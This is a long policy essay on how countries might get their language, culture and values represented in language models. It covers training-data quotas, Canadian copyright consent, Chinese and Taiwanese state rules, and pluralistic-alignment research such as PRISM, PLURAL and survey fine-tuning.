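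### Counting training tokens

Suppose a model has a training corpus of 15 trillion tokens, as Apertus did, and a small country can supply 60 billion tokens of its own text. One pass over the national text makes up 0.4 per cent of the training. To reach a higher share without finding more text, the developer has to run the same text through the model again:

passes = (quota × total tokens) ÷ national tokens

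A 1 per cent quota requires 150 billion national tokens, or 2.5 passes. A 5 per cent quota requires 750 billion, or 12.5 passes.

Researchers have studied what such repetition is worth, because developers are running short of good text in every language. For *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff and colleagues trained about 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. Up to four passes over the same text were almost as useful as the same quantity of new text. After that, each pass helped less, and by about 40 passes further repetition was worthless. They summarised the pattern in a formula:

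equivalent new tokens = *U* × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−*R*/15.4))]

*U* is the amount of distinct text, and *R* is the number of passes after the first. The table applies the formula to the 60-billion-token corpus.

| Quota | National tokens required | Passes | Equivalent in new text | Value retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 150 billion | 2.5 | 146 billion | 97% |
| 2% | 300 billion | 5 | 271 billion | 90% |
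| 5% | 750 billion | 12.5 | 546 billion | 73% |
| 10% | 1,500 billion | 25 | 789 billion | 53% |

These figures are only a rough guide. Muennighoff and colleagues repeated the whole corpus, whereas a quota would repeat one small part of it. They also measured how well a model predicts text, not how much it knows about a country. Repeating a small part can itself do damage. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), Hernandez and colleagues repeated a thousandth of the training text 100 times, so that it made up a tenth of what the model was trained on. A model with 800 million parameters then did no better than one half its size. But some repetition could improve local knowledge, because a model might need to see an obscure fact several times to retain it. On this evidence, a 1 per cent quota looks harmless, while a 5 per cent quota would waste a good deal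 of computing.

A quota would require far too much repetition for very small languages. Northern Sámi has about 42 million words of text. At two and a half tokens per word, a model would have to train on all of it more than 1,400 times to meet a 1 per cent quota.

Quotas from different countries would also have to fit into the same training corpus. A French radio station only has to satisfy French law, but a single chatbot serves people in nearly every country. If 100 countries each required 1 per cent of the corpus, their quotas would fill it and leave no room for code or mathematics. Developers could avoid this by adapting a version for each country, but few would do that for a market of two million people.

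A developer could also meet a token quota without changing what users see. It could machine-translate English web pages or fill the quota with parliamentary minutes. It could also use the national text early in pretraining, then set the model's tone and advice with the same post-training examples as before. Similarly, a radio station could meet a quota for French songs by playing them late in the evening, when fewer people are listening.

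Counting tokens would reward developers for using inefficient tokenisers. OpenAI's tokeniser splits Indian text into up to 2.5 times as many tokens as India's Chariot-1 does. If a developer made a similar improvement for the country in the example, the country's corpus would shrink from 60 billion tokens to 24 billion, and meeting the 1 per cent quota would take 6.25 passes through it instead of 2.5. A regulator could avoid this problem by counting words or characters.

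A content quota for a language model would still need a rule for which text counts as national. A quota for French text, modelled on France's radio quota, would do little for Quebec because a developer could fill it with newspapers from Paris. A quota for Canadian text would require a test of origin. Web addresses ending in ".ca" are easy to find, but many Canadians publish on ".com" sites.

### Counting answers or cited sources

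A quota on answers would at least apply to something users see, but many questions, such as those about long division, don't call for a local answer. A regulator would have to pick out questions that do, such as requests for a film to watch or a book for a ten-year-old. It could then put a few thousand of these questions to each chatbot and count the domestic titles in the answers.

A quota could work for recommendations, where many answers are equally good, but it would be harmful where one answer is more accurate. Someone who asks which airline is most punctual should get the correct answer, whatever the airline's nationality. Developers could also game the quota by tuning their models to the regulator's questions or by adding a domestic film at the bottom of every list. The added film would count even if users ignored it, just as a streaming service can meet a quota with French-language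 films that nobody opens.

Citations are easier to count. Kerche and colleagues have already counted them for news in Latin America, where the chatbots drew on domestic outlets less than search engines did. But a citation quota would be easy to evade. If an answer were based on four foreign articles, the developer could add links to three domestic articles on the same event and raise the domestic share from zero to 43 per cent without changing the answer's text. Chatbot users seldom click on links, so the domestic newspapers would gain few readers.

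To prevent this, a regulator could require the answer to draw on the domestic articles it cites. Checking that would mean comparing a new sample of answers with their sources every day. The effort might be worthwhile for news, where domestic outlets often have the best information anyway.

### China's rule on mixing sources

The existing rule closest to a training quota is Chinese, and it sets no percentage. In *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), the national cybersecurity standards committee told developers to use several sources for each language and each type of data, and to combine any foreign sources "reasonably" with domestic ones. A national standard based on this document, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and appears to keep the provision.

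The committee set numbers elsewhere. Under the 2024 text, for instance, a developer must reject a source if more than 5 per cent of its content is illegal or harmful. But the committee left the mix of domestic and foreign text undefined, which gave officials discretion and developers little idea of what would fail.

The provision also classifies sources by location, which is a poor guide to their contents. A Beijing website's summary of a Hollywood film would count as domestic. The provision's aim is security, and the same document contains rules on the values that models may express. It is hard to tell whether the mixing rule has improved any Chinese model's answers about China. Alibaba's Qwen2 did well on questions about the country, but it came out before most of these rules could have had much effect, and a company with mostly Chinese customers would train on Chinese text anyway.

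### Canada's argument about consent

Canada has had content quotas for half a century, but its debate over language models has been about whether developers need permission to train on Canadian works.

The House of Commons Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage held seven meetings on AI in the autumn of 2025 and heard from 43 witnesses. None of the 13 recommendations in its report, *Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on the Creative Industries* (2026), is a quota. The most contested one calls for "a clear opt-in consent requirement", under which developers could not train on a copyrighted work until its owner had agreed. The committee also wanted developers to disclose their training data and the government to invest in AI tools trained on text that represents Canada.

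The committee acknowledged that the two aims conflict to some extent. Developers need to use more Canadian text if Canadians are to have a larger presence in AI models, but Canadians who want control over their work need to be able to refuse to let developers use it.

Most of the cultural sector defends opt-in by demanding authorisation, remuneration and transparency together. Copyright owners can't charge for a work if developers may take it without asking, and they can't negotiate if they don't know who has used it. One witness, Chip Sutherland, compared an opt-out system to coming home to find a stranger watching television, who explains that the owner had not opted out. Music Canada objected that songs are spread across many platforms musicians don't control, so posting a notice on one website protects little. Opting out also brings no payment for past use.

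CDCE's *For a Sovereign AI in Canada* adds a cultural argument to the economic one. The coalition says copyrighted works are essential to AI that reflects Canadian culture, and asks the government to support only AI companies that pay for them.

In *AI Without Canada*, Geist replies that the opt-in rule would produce models with less Canadian content. Canada's output is a small fraction of the world's training text, so a developer facing thousands of negotiations could leave it out. Geist cites the Online News Act of 2023 as a precedent. It required large platforms to pay for news, and Meta responded by blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada.

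The precedent is a serious warning, but Google agreed to pay Canadian publishers C$100 million a year under the same law. This may be because a search engine is visibly worse without Canadian news, whereas Facebook could manage without it. Probably few users would notice if a language model lacked Canadian novels, but more would notice if a chatbot could not answer questions about that morning's Canadian news. If so, an opt-in rule would work better for current journalism than for the older books and articles from which models learn about a country.

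How much the committee's recommendation would change depends on what Canadian law already requires, which is disputed. CDCE says that the Copyright Act already requires prior authorisation, with limited exceptions. In that case, the recommendation would mostly restate existing law. Geist thinks most training would count as "fair dealing", the set of permitted uses that includes research and private study. If so, the recommendation would be a large change. During a government consultation in 2024, Google said that the law already allowed training, while the Canadian AI company Cohere asked for a clear statement that it does, as The Canadian Press reported in *News, cultural groups want clarity on copyright* (2026). A group of Canadian news organisations sued OpenAI in Ontario in 2024, and the case was still undecided in June 2026.

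Neither side estimated how much a model would lose without the copyrighted text. The best indication comes from Norway's Mímir experiment, in which including copyrighted text in the corpus clearly helped a model trained from scratch but made little difference to one built on Mistral. Canada's loss might be even smaller in English, because Americans write about Canada and a good deal of Canadian text is free to use. The loss could be larger for French-speaking communities outside Quebec. Marc-Olivier Ducharme, a witness from the arts organisation Sporobole, told the committee that developers had collected less data about Acadian culture than about Quebec's, and that this made biases against Acadian culture stronger.

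Some communities would prefer to be left out of language models. The Indigenous Screen Office asked the government to prohibit the use of AI to gather and generate material about Indigenous ceremonies and traditions. A quota that rewarded developers for collecting such material would make this problem worse. Another witness described a closed model that Inuit communities are developing for translation and for access to their heritage, based on Inuktitut text from the education system. A model like this does not improve ChatGPT's answers about Inuit life, and the communities may prefer that.

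### The national strategy

Two months after the committee reported, the Government of Canada published *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. The strategy declares that Canadian AI "must support, reflect, and project Canadian culture", and that AI should capture the idioms and cultural contexts of Canadian French. Of its $2.3 billion in new and expanded funding, it promises $50 million for a programme to help artists use AI on their own terms. Culture is not among its five priority sectors.

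The word "copyright" does not appear in the 50-page document, as Global News reported in *Canada’s AI strategy doesn’t mention copyright. Ottawa says ‘stay tuned’*. The government committed itself to the goal that both sides share without addressing their disagreement over copyright. The culture minister, Marc Miller, had said in March that current law does and should protect creators and that people need proper compensation. That is close to CDCE's position, but it isn't a promise to reject a training exception.

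### Consent rules in other countries

If Canada adopted the committee's proposal, its rules would be stricter than those of the places Geist compares it with. The European Union allows developers to mine published works unless the owner reserves the rights in a form that software can read, and the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect these reservations. Japan and Singapore don't let owners opt out.

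| Jurisdiction | May developers train without asking? | What owners can do |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, unless the owner has opted out | Reserve their rights in machine-readable form |
| Japan | Yes | Object if the use unreasonably harms their interests |
| Singapore | Yes, including for commercial use | Nothing comparable to an opt-out |
| Canada at present | Disputed | Sue, or negotiate a licence |
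| Canada under the committee's proposal | No | Agree, refuse or set a price |

Canada would not be entirely alone. CDCE notes that Australia ruled out a copyright exception for AI training in October 2025. British ministers had preferred an exception with an opt-out, but after strong opposition from the creative industries they told Parliament that the government "no longer has a preferred option". CDCE slightly overstates this when it says that Britain abandoned the exception.

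It would be hard to test whether models are more accurate about countries with permissive copyright laws, because developers train one model on text from the whole world, often in the United States, and copyright law mostly applies where the copying takes place. A Japanese exception therefore helps companies that train in Japan more than it adds Japanese novels to an American model's training data. A strict law has the same limit. If Canada required consent but an American company copied the works in Texas, Canadian copyright owners might struggle to enforce the law, while a Canadian start-up would have to comply.

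A country that builds a sovereign model as an alternative to ChatGPT risks ending up with one trained on less national text than its foreign rivals. Norway avoided this by having the state pay for the newspapers.

### Open corpora and licensed text

A government could get more national text into models without forcing anyone to use it. The cheapest way is to publish a clean corpus that anyone may train on. Foreign developers could train on it too, so it could improve the chatbots people already use. Geist favours this general approach, including fewer costly barriers to data and more public AI systems.

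Free text has limits, however. Norway's collection of state documents has 1.89 billion tokens of Bokmål, which would make up just over 0.01 per cent of a 15-trillion-token corpus. Civil servants wrote most of it. Developers might filter it out or give it little weight, though they are more likely to use a well-labelled corpus than to search the web for Norwegian themselves.

Several witnesses in Canada preferred "data trusts", in which artists and communities decide who may use their material and on what terms. The committee recommended supporting the trusts. They suit communities that care most about control, but each condition a trust imposes makes a large foreign developer less likely to use the material.

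Developers can license the books and newspapers that open corpora lack. The committee noted that the three largest record companies licensed their catalogues to an AI music start-up, Klay, in November 2025, so consent is workable for owners with large catalogues. A poetry publisher in New Brunswick is in a weaker position and would probably need a collecting society to negotiate for it. Jonathan Roberge, a researcher who testified, warned that licensing for music streaming had not given artists enough to live on.

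The Norwegian agreement covers only the National Library's own models. A government could instead buy rights broad enough to let any developer train on the text. Taxpayers would then subsidise some of the richest companies in the world, which would be hard to defend in an election. But if the aim is to improve the answers most citizens receive, buying these rights is more direct than building a model that few of them use.

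### Procurement tests and reporting duties

Governments are large customers for AI, so they can set conditions for suppliers without passing a new law. For example, News Media Canada, which represents newspapers, wants companies on the Canadian government's supplier list to pledge that they won't use content without permission.

The strategy also makes a different kind of promise, that AI systems within the government "will perform equally well in both official languages". This is closer to a cultural standard than anything else in the document, and officials could test whether systems meet it. They could put the same requests to a system in French and English, and have native speakers from Quebec and New Brunswick mark the replies. They could also add questions on local life, keeping them secret and replacing them every year so that suppliers could not train their systems on them.

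The two conditions might conflict. A model trained only on authorised text could answer questions about Acadian life less well than one trained on everything its supplier could copy, so a government that adopted both conditions would have to decide which mattered more. A procurement test would also directly improve only what the government buys. The public would benefit if the supplier improved its main model, but not if it made a special version for Ottawa.

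Reporting duties have the broadest support. CDCE wants developers to disclose their training data, and *An AI Transparency Act for Canada* (Geist, 2026) proposes a law requiring it. The Government of Canada (2026) consulted on AI transparency from July to September. It is considering whether developers should have to tell rights-holders about the copyrighted material they use, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ottawa launches public consultations on AI transparency*. At present, artists often learn by chance that their work has been used. The rapper Cadence Weapon found 129 of his songs in datasets for training music generators, according to The Canadian Press' *'It's high-tech theft'* (2026). The Atlantic had uncovered four such datasets by searching research papers and data-sharing sites.

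Developers object that their training mix is a trade secret. Patrick Rogers of Music Canada replied that people can know the ingredients of a Pepsi without knowing how to make one. Alexandra Kearney, an AI entrepreneur, said that it is hard to trace a model's answer back to the works that shaped it. Developers could list their training content without doing this, and the EU already makes them publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of it, though how much detail is sufficient is open to argument.

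For cultural purposes, totals would be more useful than a list of titles. A developer could report how many words it used from each country and language, how many were machine-translated and how often it repeated them during training. It would have to estimate the country for many web pages, but even a rough figure would show whether Canadian French made up a tenth or a thousandth of the French text. Because a model may learn little from some of the text it is trained on, the developer should also publish its scores on tests written by people in each country. Unlike quotas, these requirements would not take up space in the training text, so 100 countries could impose them on the same model.

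## Pluralistic alignment and the question of who speaks for a nation

A procurement test can show whether a model knows about Acadian life, but not what the model should say when Acadians disagree. Researchers in pluralistic alignment study this problem. They want models that can serve people with different values, instead of models trained towards one averaged set of preferences.

### Three ways to answer one question

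Families in most countries argue about whether grown-up children should take an ageing parent into their home. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three quite different ways a model could be "pluralistic" about such a question.

Under Overton pluralism, the model gives every reasonable answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas a public finds acceptable at a given time. The reply would explain why many people think children owe their parents this care, why others think a good care home is kinder to everyone, and why the choice may depend on money, health and who would do the work. An answer counts as reasonable if some evidence supports it or a significant part of the population agrees with it. Developers may add restrictions, for safety, for example.

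Under steerable pluralism, the model adopts the outlook a user asks for. If a woman writes that she is a devout Hindu and wants advice that reflects her faith, the reply starts from her duties to her parents. Cultural prompting is a simple form of steering. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes personalisation, where a model adapts to one user, as another.

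Under distributional pluralism, a model gives each answer about as often as the population would. If 60 per cent of a country would say "yes", 30 per cent "it depends" and 10 per cent "no", a model asked the same question 1,000 times should give those answers about 600, 300 and 100 times.

Each version requires someone to make an awkward decision. For an Overton answer, a developer has to decide which opinions to include. If the range is too wide, a fringe opinion appears next to a mainstream one as though they had equal support. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, though they note that models are bad at this. For steering, a developer has to decide which outlooks to refuse, and a request as broad as "answer as a Hindu" can produce a stereotype. For distributional pluralism, someone has to choose the population, and if a tenth of that population holds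 a cruel opinion, a tenth of the answers will express it.

### Measuring the distance from a public

The distributional version is the easiest to measure. One common measure is total variation, which is half the sum of the differences between two sets of percentages:

TV(*P*, *Q*) = ½ × Σ |*P*(*i*) − *Q*(*i*)|

Suppose a model prompted to respond as a person from this country answers yes 95 per cent of the time, "it depends" 5 per cent and never no. The differences from the public's 60, 30 and 10 per cent are 0.35, 0.25 and 0.10. Half their sum is 0.35, so 35 out of every 100 answers would have to change for the model to match the public. The model's most common answer is the same as the public's, but the other two answers fall from 40 per cent of the total to 5 per cent.

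Total variation ignores the order of the answers. When the options form a scale, researchers often prefer the Wasserstein distance, which counts a change from "yes" to "no" as twice as large as one from "yes" to "it depends". In the example, 25 per cent of the answers have to move one step and 10 per cent two steps, which gives a distance of 0.45. Dividing by the largest possible value, 2, gives 0.225.

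Sorensen and colleagues used a third measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance, to compare models' answers before and after post-training with those of real survey respondents. A distance of 0 means a perfect match.

| Model | Japan, before | Japan, after | United States, before | United States, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
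| Llama 2 7B | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| GPT-3 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Post-training moved every model away from both publics. The Japanese and American publics were only 0.26 apart, closer to each other than any of these models was to either. These are old models, and the researchers were unsure whether the two GPT-3 versions were the same model before and after post-training. The better scores before post-training also don't prove that the models had learned what Japanese people think. Whatever it knows about a divided public, a model that spreads its answers widely will often be closer to that public than one that always gives the same answer.

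Newer methods reduce the distance without retraining the model. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) reports distances 8.8 to 15.6 per cent smaller than those of an earlier method on one set of global opinion questions. On a second benchmark, the improvement was 16.1 per cent for countries with plentiful resources but only 3.4 per cent for those with few, where models tend to do worst.

Even a perfect match could be a strange goal for a chatbot that gives advice. If the model's answers follow the 60/30/10 split whoever is asking, the chance that a user gets the answer she agrees with is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 46 per cent. A model that always said yes would agree with 60 per cent of users. Agreement isn't the same as good advice, but a daughter with one decision to make doesn't benefit from 999 other people receiving a representative mix of answers. Distributional pluralism makes more sense when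 a model stands in for a population, such as when a researcher tests a questionnaire.

### What people choose when they are offered alternatives

To train a pluralistic model, developers need to know how people's preferences differ. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 models in late 2023. They asked each person to have six conversations: two about anything, two about something connected with their values and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening message of each conversation. The participant rated each answer on a sliding scale and continued talking with the model whose answer they liked best.

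The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. In the representative American sample, people shown the most popular model beside three random others would choose it at most 45 per cent of the time. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone.

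That is probably right, but the 45 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. Random choice among four answers would give 25 per cent, so the winner did quite well, and the ratings also reflected things like length, formatting and refusals. The disagreement about answers among people who had asked the same thing is better evidence. One group of near-identical opening messages asked whether God exists, and seven of the senders were religious and seven were not.

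Kirk and colleagues also simulated what happens when one group chooses a model for everybody. The average American did slightly better when 100 white Americans chose than when a representative 100 did, but Americans who weren't white did worse.

A developer can avoid this only by deciding in advance how to weigh one group against another. Suppose three equally large groups rate one answer 9, 9 and 2, and another 6, 6 and 6. A developer who maximises average satisfaction would choose the first, which averages 6.7 against 6, while one who prioritises the least satisfied group would choose the second. Sorensen and colleagues give a formula that moves gradually between these two rules, but no formula can determine which rule is fair.

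PRISM's participants all spoke English, and they were disproportionately white, Western and educated. A larger project at Meta addressed the language problem but found another, which is that people can only choose from the answers they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, with four possible answers to each. In most sets, two answers leaned in opposite directions on a dimension of the World Values Survey map, one was balanced, and one was an ordinary answer from Llama. For example, one answer to a person struggling with a loss might offer comfort that appeals to faith, while another might offer comfort that doesn't.

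In all five countries, people's choices varied widely. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values, and they matched only 41 per cent of people's preference scores. The comparison is slightly uneven because people picked from a menu, while the models wrote freely and GPT-4o judged the results. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models became more traditional in Hindi.

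This sameness undermines the usual way of collecting preferences. If a developer generates four answers independently and all four are secular, a religious user can't show a preference for a religious one. To fix this, the Meta team asked one model for four answers at once "that represent diverse values". The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 per cent, so the models could already produce such answers but didn't by default.

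The team then fine-tuned models towards each set of values. Models trained on ordinary candidate answers did little better than the originals, while those trained on the varied answers beat the originals about 70 to 90 per cent of the time. A judge model both labelled the preferred answers and scored the results, so the experiment shows that models could learn the values, but not that any users were happier.

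The resulting dataset, Community Alignment, has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people, and two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Italy, the smallest of its five countries, has almost 60 million people. Collecting the same data in Slovenia would cost about as much per answer and serve far fewer users.

### Fine-tuning models on surveys

Social scientists have already surveyed representative samples in many small countries about their values, so training on those surveys could be much cheaper. Czolgowski and Iyasele tried this in their September 2026 study. They described 63 types of people by country, sex, age and education, and asked each model 100 times per type to rate how important God was in that person's life, from 1 to 10.

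Before this training, the models matched real answers poorly. Among American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, 37 per cent had answered 10, but the Polish model Bielik answered 5 about 90 per cent of the time. For each model, the researchers took the five types of people on which it did worst and trained it on those people's answers to other questions, leaving out religion. All five types were American for Bielik and Chinese for the Chinese model Qwen. The table shows the change in Wasserstein distance from real answers, so a minus sign is an improvement.

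| Types of people | Bielik, trained on Americans | Qwen, trained on Chinese people |
|---|---|---|
| The five types used in training | −16.8% | +13.9% |
| Other Americans | +6.3% | −13.5% |
| Slovaks | −10.4% | +1.6% |
| Other Chinese people | +50.2% | +27.6% |

Bielik improved on its five targets but became much worse at representing Chinese people. The training had raised its answers about God for everyone. This suited Slovaks, who are about as religious as Americans, but was badly wrong for China, where more than half of respondents had answered 1. Bielik's five worst types were all American before the training and all Chinese, mostly elderly, afterwards. A developer who checked only the average over all the types left out of the training would have found no significant harm.

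Qwen got worse even on the people it was trained to represent. It has 4 billion parameters to Bielik's 11 billion, but the study can't show whether size was the reason. The training method may also have been a poor fit for the goal, because it taught the models the most common answer to each question rather than the spread of answers. The results also come from just one question and three countries, with Slovakia used in place of Poland.

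Training a separate version for each country would prevent this kind of spillover. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) did so in *PLURAL* for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They had language models turn each survey respondent's answers into everyday dilemmas, each with two replies, one of which the respondent would probably prefer. The full dataset has about 500,000 such comparisons, based on 100 people in each of 20 countries.

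The researchers tested the five versions of Llama 3.1 8B against GLOBE, a separate study of national cultures based on middle managers. The average error fell by between 15.7 per cent (Japan) and 27.7 per cent (India), while just telling the model the user's country reduced it by 1.4 to 6.3 per cent. Evaluators who did not know which model had written each reply judged the trained model's reply more typical of their country's values 72 per cent of the time in India, 71 per cent in Japan and 58 per cent in Brazil, though the Brazilian result could be due to chance. They saw only the dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most, so users would probably notice a smaller difference in ordinary conversations.

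The five national versions still resembled each other far more than the five countries do. They kept only about 18 per cent of the variation between the countries' real profiles. Training the models to imitate the preferred replies, instead of comparing pairs of replies, kept 30 per cent. A government that used this method would get a model somewhat closer to its people, but the model would still have much in common with other countries' models.

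### Is the nation the right unit?

All this work on national alignment assumes that it makes sense to align a model with a country. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, tested the assumption with ten models and 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey, from 29 European countries and Israel. They scored how close each respondent's answers were to each model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the gaps between some groups' average scores.

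| Groups compared (better-matched group first) | Gap |
|---|---|
| Swedes and Bulgarians | 0.090 |
| Protestants and Muslims | 0.051 |
| People living comfortably and people in financial difficulty | 0.039 |
| Women and men | 0.010 |

The study gives fairly good support for treating the nation as a meaningful category. A person's country alone explained between 7 and 28 per cent of the differences in individual scores, depending on the model, about as much as 15 social traits together, including age, education, income and religion. The gaps between countries also hardly shrank after adjusting for the mix of people in each. Having fewer rich graduates, for example, doesn't fully explain why Bulgarians are poorly matched.

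But country and social traits together explained only 28 to 43 per cent of the differences in how close people were to a model. For most of the models, country mattered much less on the 21 questions about personal values, such as the importance of tradition or adventure, than on questions about public issues. Wightman and colleagues think opinions on public issues may reflect a country's political climate and media.

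(A high score is not always a sign of good representation. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average, and it was one of two models that tended to choose the middle of the scale, which is never very far from anybody.)

National averages can hide an even split in opinion, and they hide small minorities almost completely. If 5 per cent of a country averages 9 on a ten-point scale and everyone else averages 3, the national average is only 3.3. In the European data, Muslims were the worst-matched social group, and people who didn't feel part of their country's ethnic majority were also matched less well than average. National alignment would not necessarily help either group.

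Researchers would often miss the problem, too. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a review of 105 cultural benchmarks, 97.1 per cent of which focused on majority groups. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (2025) criticises benchmarks that assign norms by country, on the grounds that states are products of colonisation, migration and politics rather than natural cultural units. This is a good reason to distrust generalisations about "Chinese culture", for example, but nations still matter because a country's schools, courts and broadcasters give its people a lot in common, including the issues they disagree about.

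Some Indigenous groups want authority over their data, whether or not a model represents them well. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected more than 300 hours of recorded Māori speech from volunteers to build its own speech recognition. It has refused to give the recordings to large technology companies, and it shares its work under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. If the New Zealand government took such recordings for a national model without consent, the model might produce better Māori, but Māori people would again have lost control of their language.

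A person may also reject the majority's view. *Whose Norms?* (2026) introduces PACT, a test made of social situations in which somebody's preference may conflict with the norm of the country where the scene takes place. The model has to decide whether to follow the culture or allow the preference. *Whose Norms?* also surveyed 200 people in five countries about such situations, recording separately what they would choose and what they thought the norm was.

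People's own views need to be distinguished from what they think is typical of their country, because they can be wrong about their own society. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) found that most young married men in Saudi Arabia privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. A model trained on what Saudis considered typical would have repeated the mistake and made it look official. Agarwal and colleagues asked PLURAL's evaluators this sort of question, about which reply was more typical of values in their country, because the evaluators were mostly young men and could not speak for everyone's preferences.

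### When a government defines the nation's values

A government can settle these arguments by declaring the nation's values. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". The Communist Party's official list has 12, including prosperity, democracy, freedom, equality, harmony and patriotism. Few people would object to most of these words, but the party decides what they mean. The same article of the measures forbids content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system or harms the country's image.

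The security requirements of 2024, which also contain the rule on mixing domestic and foreign sources, make this testable. A developer has to keep at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and at most 5 per cent of the second, which covers subjects such as China's political system, customs and history. Developers therefore cannot safely have their models avoid talking about China, and have to make sure that what the models say is acceptable.

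Defenders of these rules can say that somebody chooses every model's values. The Chinese government, which is responsible for about a sixth of humanity, chooses them in China, while a few companies that no Chinese person can influence choose them in California. Many Chinese people may also share the official preference for stability. The argument is a fair criticism of American companies that describe their own choices as neutral.

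It doesn't make the rules a form of representation, however. If a model represents a people, then a change in what they think should eventually change its answers, even if the government doesn't want it to. Under the Chinese rules, the model's answers instead influence what people think. Surveys can't fully solve the problem, because people who fear the consequences of an honest answer may give the official one, and a model trained on the survey would learn it.

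Such rules also don't guarantee that a Chinese model resembles Chinese people. When Czolgowski and Iyasele asked Qwen to answer as various Chinese people, it mostly rated the importance of God at 7 or 8, while the real average was 2.8. Its ratings also don't fit the officially atheist party. The model was small and answered in English, but its developer, Alibaba, operates under these rules.

Minorities have the most to lose when a state speaks for the nation. China's law on ethnic unity, in force since mid-2026, makes Mandarin the basic language of teaching and forbids parents to instil ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. Lopez and Ottinger (2026), in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, expect AI to help enforce the law because it is so broad that people could not do all the monitoring it requires. States have used language technology in this way before. Kayser-Bril recalls that in the mid-1930s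 Moscow required the Soviet Union's languages to use the Cyrillic alphabet and treated other scripts as seditious. A model fluent in Uyghur or Tibetan could help children learn to read, but it could also help the police read their parents' messages.

Training data can bring official values into a model, as a case in Taiwan shows. In October 2023 Academia Sinica, the national research academy, released a small experimental model and withdrew it within days. Users had found that it gave the national day as 1 October, which is the national day of the People's Republic, and named Xi Jinping as the country's leader. The developers had adapted Llama 2 using example answers from mainland China, converted into the traditional characters used in Taiwan.

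Taiwan's government was already paying for an alternative called TAIDE, the Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine, partly to avoid depending on mainland models. Its first public version, released in April 2024, was also adapted from Llama 2, with further training on Taiwanese text in traditional characters. Taiwan has one of the better cases for a national model because its 23 million people share a written language with 1.4 billion in mainland China, whose government claims the island and regulates what models may say about it.

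But TAIDE is a state project as well, and Taiwanese people disagree about what Taiwan is. In National Chengchi University's polls in 2024, a little over 60 per cent called themselves Taiwanese and about 30 per cent both Taiwanese and Chinese. A model that began its answers with "we Taiwanese, who are not Chinese" would misrepresent roughly a third of the population. Unlike in China, journalists and opposition parties in Taiwan can point this out, voters can replace the government, and anyone who dislikes TAIDE can use another model.

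### National values, universal rights and individual choice

Suppose most people in a country tell pollsters that men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce, and an employer there asks a model to choose between a man and a woman. If the model should defer to national values, it should presumably favour the man. PLURAL contains training examples that support this choice. According to the PLURAL paper, if a respondent said that men deserve priority, or that bribery is justifiable, the method "faithfully generates data justifying those positions". The paper leaves it to others to decide what to do about such data.

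The case for deference is that people have to live with each other under norms they have worked out together, and that a foreign company has no mandate to overrule them. But the woman applying for the job is also a member of the nation, and a majority's opinion doesn't give them a right to her salary. Nearly every state has also ratified the United Nations convention against discrimination against women, though often with reservations, so a model that refused to favour the man would often be following a commitment the country's own government had made.

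Supporters of deference reasonably answer that developers stretch the idea of universal rights to cover their own tastes. The American Anthropological Association raised a similar worry in 1947, when it asked how the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations was then drafting, could avoid expressing only the values of Western Europe and America. Under Article 13, the woman in Hanoi with the job offer abroad and the widowed father has a right to leave her country, but nothing in the declaration settles whether she should. A model that advises her to set boundaries and live her own life is therefore promoting Californian values rather than defending human rights.

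Universalists can accept this and keep the list short. They could limit it to rights that states have agreed to, and to cases where following local opinion would harm somebody. The UNESCO convention on cultural diversity already limits cultural policy in a similar way. Some cases would still be hard, because governments read the same treaties differently. In PLURAL's tests, training hardly changed the models' average error on gender equality. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that existing safety training may have limited the change, and ask whether matching a less equal country would count as faithful representation or as harmful bias. For the employer's question, it would surely be both, because an accurate description of a prejudice is useful to a sociologist but harms an applicant when an employer acts on it.

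The remaining option is to let each user choose the outlook. Nobody then has to decide who speaks for Vietnam, because users in Hanoi can speak for themselves. This also suits people who don't care whether a model reflects their values. PRISM's participants rated how important that was to them from 0 to 100, and the average was 54, with a very wide spread. Factual accuracy and similar qualities averaged 86 to 89.

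One objection is that most people never change a setting, so the developer's default would still govern most conversations. Another is that people may choose badly. Someone who picks an adviser that always agrees with her will not hear what her father might be thinking. Cultural nationalists add that people maintain a culture together. If every young Icelander privately chose a Californian adviser, Icelandic culture might weaken even though nobody's rights had been violated.

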